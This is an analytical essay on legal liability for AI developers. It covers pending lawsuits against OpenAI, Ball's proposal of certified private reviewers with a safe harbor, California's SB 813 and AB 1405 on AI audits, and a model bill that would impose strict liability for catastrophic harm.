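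A suit in Hawaii relies more directly on OpenAI's promises. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff says he wants OpenAI to restore its earlier commitment to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research, and to carry out a safety framework from one of its own publications. He presents these as standards the company has publicly endorsed. To win a negligence claim, he would need much more than a broken commitment, including an injury that it caused.

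In other suits, plaintiffs use internal warnings to show that OpenAI foresaw harm. Relatives and victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman for negligence and product liability. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the killer's account over discussions of gun violence eight months before the shooting. Some members of its safety team urged OpenAI to alert the authorities, but it did not. The killer also had a second account. The case therefore involves banning dangerous users and reporting the worst of them, two measures that developers rely on in safeguard arguments.

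In *Doe*, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI ignored three warnings about her former partner. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports that one was an automated flag for activity involving "mass-casualty weapons". OpenAI allegedly restored his account afterwards. A lawyer quoted by the Daily Journal considered that decision "significantly harder to defend" than anything the model did, because a person made it with full information. If he is right, a developer's written response policy may matter in court mainly as a record of what its staff should have done after a warning.

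The Florida State University suits may produce an early ruling on criminal misuse. Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general as saying that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. A court deciding negligence would instead examine what people at OpenAI did. OpenAI asked a federal court in late November to dismiss the amended claims, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), and the court does not seem to have ruled yet.

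Only one of the suits is directly about catastrophic risk, and it does not seek compensation for a catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that four non-profit groups sued five developers in November to block their development of AI models. The groups quote executives' warnings to show that the companies know their systems could cause disaster. Those warnings are useful evidence that the companies foresaw the risk, but not of the injury that a negligence claim requires.

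State governments are relying mostly on consumer law. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair practices and of creating a public nuisance. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued the company, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). These cases could establish that a safety claim was misleading without deciding how much care a developer owes.

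The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the suit, allowing product liability claims to proceed. The ruling meant only that the claimant could win if she proved her allegations. Before she had to prove them, the company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable tort claims settle and that the rest can take years, so courts may be slow to reach a judgment on catastrophic misuse even after someone has a claim to bring.

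## Should passing an outside review protect a developer from liability?

A developer may wait years to learn whether a jury thinks its precautions were adequate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes settling the question in advance by having a private reviewer judge the developer's practices. A developer that passed would be protected from lawsuits over what other people do with its models.

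### Ball's bargain

Under the proposal, a government commission would license private reviewers. Each reviewer would publish its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that meet them, and audit those developers once a year. Developers would decide whether to take part and which reviewer to use. Certified developers would get a safe harbor, a legal protection that would block every tort claim, including negligence and product liability, for harm that results from users' misuse of a model.

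A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover liability under statutes such as consumer-protection laws. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so victims of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could still sue.

If the victims of a novice's attack sued the developer that promised 1,000 hours of red-teaming and stopped after 600, ordinary law would require them to prove that stopping early was careless. If the developer was certified, they would have to prove gross negligence or worse, which is much harder.

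Ball thinks this is fair because the law already treats other basic technologies this way. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and an electricity company may be liable for a fire its power lines start but not for a crime someone commits using electricity. Ball argues that because intelligence contributes to almost everything people do, nearly any misuse of AI is foreseeable, and liability based on foreseeability would have no natural limit. He also objects that judges and juries without expertise would set the first standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them.

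The comparison with the phone company is weaker than it looks, because AI developers already run classifiers on requests and train models to refuse some of them, while a phone company does not normally listen to its customers' calls. Ball also acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

He also criticises lawsuits as a way to compensate people. Roughly half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But the vaccine programme pays people who give up the chance to sue. Ball's outline includes no compensation fund, so victims of an ordinary careless mistake would get nothing from a certified developer.

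How much injured people would lose depends on how strict the reviewers are. Ball wants developers to meet a heightened standard of care. If the reviewers demanded more than reasonable care, a certified developer that followed their standards would usually win a negligence suit anyway, and the safe harbor would mainly spare it legal costs and the risk of a mistaken verdict. If they demanded less, the safe harbor would defeat claims that deserved to succeed.

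### Reviewers who compete for clients

Ball wants several reviewers to compete. He expects competition to keep costs down and encourage new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor developers. Some reviewers might specialise in open-weight models or in start-ups. But developers choose their own reviewer, so a strict reviewer may lose business to a lenient one.

His answer is to let the commission revoke the licence of any reviewer it finds negligent, which would also end the protection of every developer that reviewer had certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a reviewer known to be lax, because another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits.

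The threat of revocation works only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient reviewer saves a developer $30 million a year in testing and delays, and that losing protection would cost it $1 billion. If the chance of revocation is 1% a year, the expected annual cost is $10 million, and the developer is better off keeping the lenient reviewer. Switching to a stricter one would save it money only if the chance exceeded 3%.

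A commission might also hesitate to revoke a reviewer's licence. If one reviewer had certified most of the industry, its mistakes would matter most, but revoking its licence would expose careful and careless developers alike to liability. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" meant for serious misconduct. The commission would also audit reviewers periodically, which might reveal leniency before anyone got hurt.

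Another problem is that many of the people qualified to review frontier developers have worked for them and may own their shares. Ball suggests making staff at reviewing organizations sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off those organizations' boards, or limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

Ball would also accept weaker protection. The safe harbor could stop at a certain number of deaths or at, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, or for all claims, the law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims prove otherwise. He expects some developers would then decline to take part.

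### How California's bill lost its shield

The first AI version of California's SB 813 proposed something close to Ball's bargain. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the versions of the bill, shows that it originally dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep client records, before legislators replaced the text.

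| Stage | Outside reviewer | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version | Private body designated by the attorney general | Certification is a defence to liability |
| Next version | The same | Courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care |
| Later version | Independent verification organization designated by a new state commission | None |
| Amendments of July 2026 | Auditors using the commission's standards | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
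| Law signed in September 2026 | Auditors, some of them designated by a state agency as independent verification organizations | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The first AI version was the most generous to developers, who could have defended a suit over injury or property damage by proving that their model was certified when the harm occurred. The next version let victims rebut the presumption of reasonable care. Victims already have to prove carelessness in a negligence suit, so the value of this presumption to a developer depends on how much evidence is needed to rebut it.

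In June 2025, AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) still described California's SB 813 as protecting developers from liability if they complied with third-party standards. That protection was gone by the time the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill for a hearing on 1 July 2026 (*SB 813*, 2026). Trade associations still opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-person commission could know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care and transport. The enacted version drops the commission and gives its work to the state's Government Operations Agency, with working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

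Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary, and the law does not require any developer to hire a reviewer.

Other states have considered similar reviewers. In a letter opposing SB 813, the trade association TechNet pointed to Ohio's HB 628 and a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5, and warned that developers could face conflicting best practices. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organization twice a year to check their compliance and assess whether their frameworks are adequate.

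Compulsory review weakens the case for a safe harbor. Ball offers developers protection from lawsuits to persuade them to volunteer for review, but a legislature that can require review has less reason to give up victims' right to sue. However, the audits that Illinois will require mainly check compliance, so a legislature might still offer a safe harbor in exchange for a more thorough review.

### What an audit does in a California court

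A law firm's article on Mondaq tells companies that, under SB 813, an audit "can help mitigate legal liability for AI harms". This advice rests on section 8898.4(b) of the Government Code, which the bill added. The section covers lawsuits over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system. According to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that somebody performed an audit in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

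This provision lets a developer tell the jury about its audit. It does not create a defence or a presumption of reasonable care, limit damages, or shift the burden of proof. It doesn't specify which side the audit should help, and it refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the developer passed. A developer whose auditor found serious faults could still show that it was audited, but the victims would probably want the jury to see the auditor's findings. The law firm concedes that the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear.

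The phrase "a standard identified under this chapter" creates another difficulty. An earlier version required the commission to write standards for auditors. The enacted law instead requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards while it decides which auditors qualify as independent verification organizations. Until the agency identifies those standards, a developer can't be sure that its audit counts. The provision also doesn't require that the audit be done by an independent verification organization.

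The same section also protects developers by providing that failure to comply with a standard under SB 813 does not by itself create liability. A developer that refuses an audit therefore hasn't broken this law, though victims could still argue that a reasonable developer would have agreed to the audit.

The provision on audits resembles the ordinary rule that complying with a safety regulation is evidence of care but not a full defence, since regulations often set minimum requirements and can fall behind the technology. The rule has exceptions, and Ball notes that many states have given defences to companies that had products approved by a federal regulator or otherwise met federal standards.

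A full defence is easiest to justify when the regulator has examined the particular danger, seen the evidence and had the power to refuse approval. The British offshore regulator meets all three conditions before it accepts a safety case. A California auditor may have checked only that a developer's controls satisfy state law, which is little evidence that the developer promised enough.

A reviewer's approval would deserve more weight in court if the reviewer had tested the whole safety case, including the developer's choice of risk limit. Even then, a presumption of reasonable care seems better than immunity, because victims could still rebut it by showing that the developer had withheld evidence from the reviewer or changed the model after the review.

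### Who may audit

AB 1405, which Newsom signed with SB 813, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs in order to comply with state law.

The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lets auditors register without first proving to the agency that they are competent. They must supply their contact details, any certifications, a description of their services in up to 500 words and the standards they apply, and they must have the skills to do each audit competently. To become an independent verification organization, an auditor must also satisfy the agency that it can assess an AI system's risks and explain its methods.

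AB 1405 has fairly strict rules on independence. Auditors may not examine their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was employed by the developer and had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. Accountants licensed in California can follow the rules of their own profession instead.

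Earlier versions of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start work there the day after it ends. An auditor hoping for a job might judge the company leniently even without discussing one.

The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as in Ball's plan. SB 813 bars an independent verification organization from accepting payment that depends on its findings. If an auditor breaks the rules in AB 1405, the agency can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the violation, but the auditor's clients do not lose any legal protection. A developer therefore risks less by using a lenient auditor than it would under Ball's plan, but it also gains less, because a lax auditor's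 certificate cannot block a lawsuit and victims can attack the auditor's work before the jury.

An auditor's report could also help the victims directly. It must describe the results, any deficiencies, how the developer could fix them where appropriate, and anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess. If the audit covers the developer's internal safety standards, the report must also say whether the developer followed them. The auditor has to keep the report and supporting records for at least ten years. If the report recommended stronger account checks and the developer ignored that recommendation, a jury might find the report more persuasive than the victims' own experts.

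Newsom soon tried to speed up both laws. His Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September required the agency to publish its criteria for independent verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. The law firm's article gives two dates for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027, both more than a year before AB 1405's deadline. According to the article, the ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

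The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise on stronger measures. These included placing independent verification organizations inside frontier AI companies to verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. Verifying a risk assessment would come closer to reviewing a safety case than auditing internal controls does, and it would give a court better evidence of whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

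### Making developers pay whatever care they took

In contrast, the Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make a frontier developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm that its model causes, so passing a review would not protect it against such a claim. The bill declares the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, as Weil wants courts to do.

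Under the bill, catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries don't have to come from one event. A developer reaches the threshold if its models together cause 100 deaths in any 12 months, so the bill could cover separate deaths linked to a chatbot as well as a single attack. But a family suing over one of those deaths might have to prove 99 others to use the bill. If it couldn't, it would have to sue for negligence or product liability.

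A developer could not rely on an inability argument either. The bill covers only models capable of harm on this scale, and victims who prove that a model caused a catastrophe also prove that it was capable of one. The developer also could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

Rhode Island's S0358, which was before a state senate committee in June 2025, took a position in between. According to AI Frontiers, the bill would make a developer liable to injured people who were not users if the model's behaviour would count as negligent or intentional wrongdoing in a person. Victims would have to show that the model's behaviour was wrongful, but not that the developer itself was careless.

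### Which approach would work better?

The model bill would make cases much easier for victims to prove, but victims would still need to show that the AI model caused their harm. The earlier worked example shows how much difference this requirement makes. In that example, novices' attacks caused 13 expected deaths a year without the assistant. In the table below, the third column compares each level of protection to safeguards that triple an attacker's time, and the fourth compares it to having no assistant.

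| Safeguards | Expected deaths a year | Share due to weakened safeguards | Share due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple the time an attacker needs | 19 | None | 32% |
| Only double it | 34 | 44% | 62% |
| None | 92 | 79% | 86% |

Victims relying on these averages would need more than 50% in the third column to win a negligence suit, or more than 50% in the fourth to win under strict liability. If the developer let its safeguards weaken until they only doubled an attacker's time, its victims would lose under negligence but win under strict liability. With the stronger safeguards, they would lose under both unless they had better evidence, such as a transcript of the attacker's conversations. Strict liability would still reward a developer for good safeguards. Under Ball's plan, victims of a certified developer would have to prove causation and at least gross negligence.

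Strict liability also gives developers less reason to fear that studying a new danger will count against them in court. A strictly liable developer pays for a catastrophe whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains by finding and fixing the problem. But the model bill leaves negligence claims in place, and victims might still use the study to seek punitive damages.

Under Ball's plan, a reviewer could require the study. But a developer that ignored the results might be reckless and lose its protection, while one that never investigated a danger the reviewer had overlooked would probably keep it. Developers would then still have an incentive not to look for new dangers.

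Neither approach deals well with losses larger than a company can pay. Under the model bill, if a developer with $10 billion causes a $50 billion catastrophe, victims can recover at most a fifth of their losses from that developer. If another frontier developer had contributed to the AI system, they could collect the rest from it, because the bill makes all the responsible developers liable for the full amount. But the bill doesn't require insurance or set up a compensation fund.

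Limited wealth weakens the incentives too. In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion to lose would save only $6 million a year by adopting a $20 million safeguard, and strict liability does not change that figure.

A reviewer could require the safeguard no matter how little the developer could pay in damages, and this is a strong argument for review before release. But if the review is voluntary, the developer may not sign up. Without the safeguard, the catastrophe had a 0.10% chance of happening each year, so a developer with no safe harbor would expect to lose $10 million a year and would not spend $20 million to avoid that. Ball's safe harbor would have to attract the developer mainly by protecting it from smaller, more common lawsuits, so it might leave many ordinary victims uncompensated to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A compulsory review would avoid this problem.

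The two plans would affect smaller firms differently. Ball's plan would let them choose a reviewer suited to their business, but a downstream builder without a certificate could become the only company left for victims to sue. The model bill would shield independent builders from strict liability but not from negligence suits. It also doesn't apply to developers that have never used more than about 10²⁶ operations in a training run, though each state could change that threshold.

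The model bill could still hurt small firms that rely on free models, because a frontier developer facing five years of strict liability for published weights might well not publish them. Ball worries that even negligence law would make developers of open models liable however careful they were, since a victim could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been safer. This may be the right result for models that could help cause a catastrophe, because nobody can recall a published copy. For weaker models, the threat of liability could deprive small firms of useful technology without preventing much harm.
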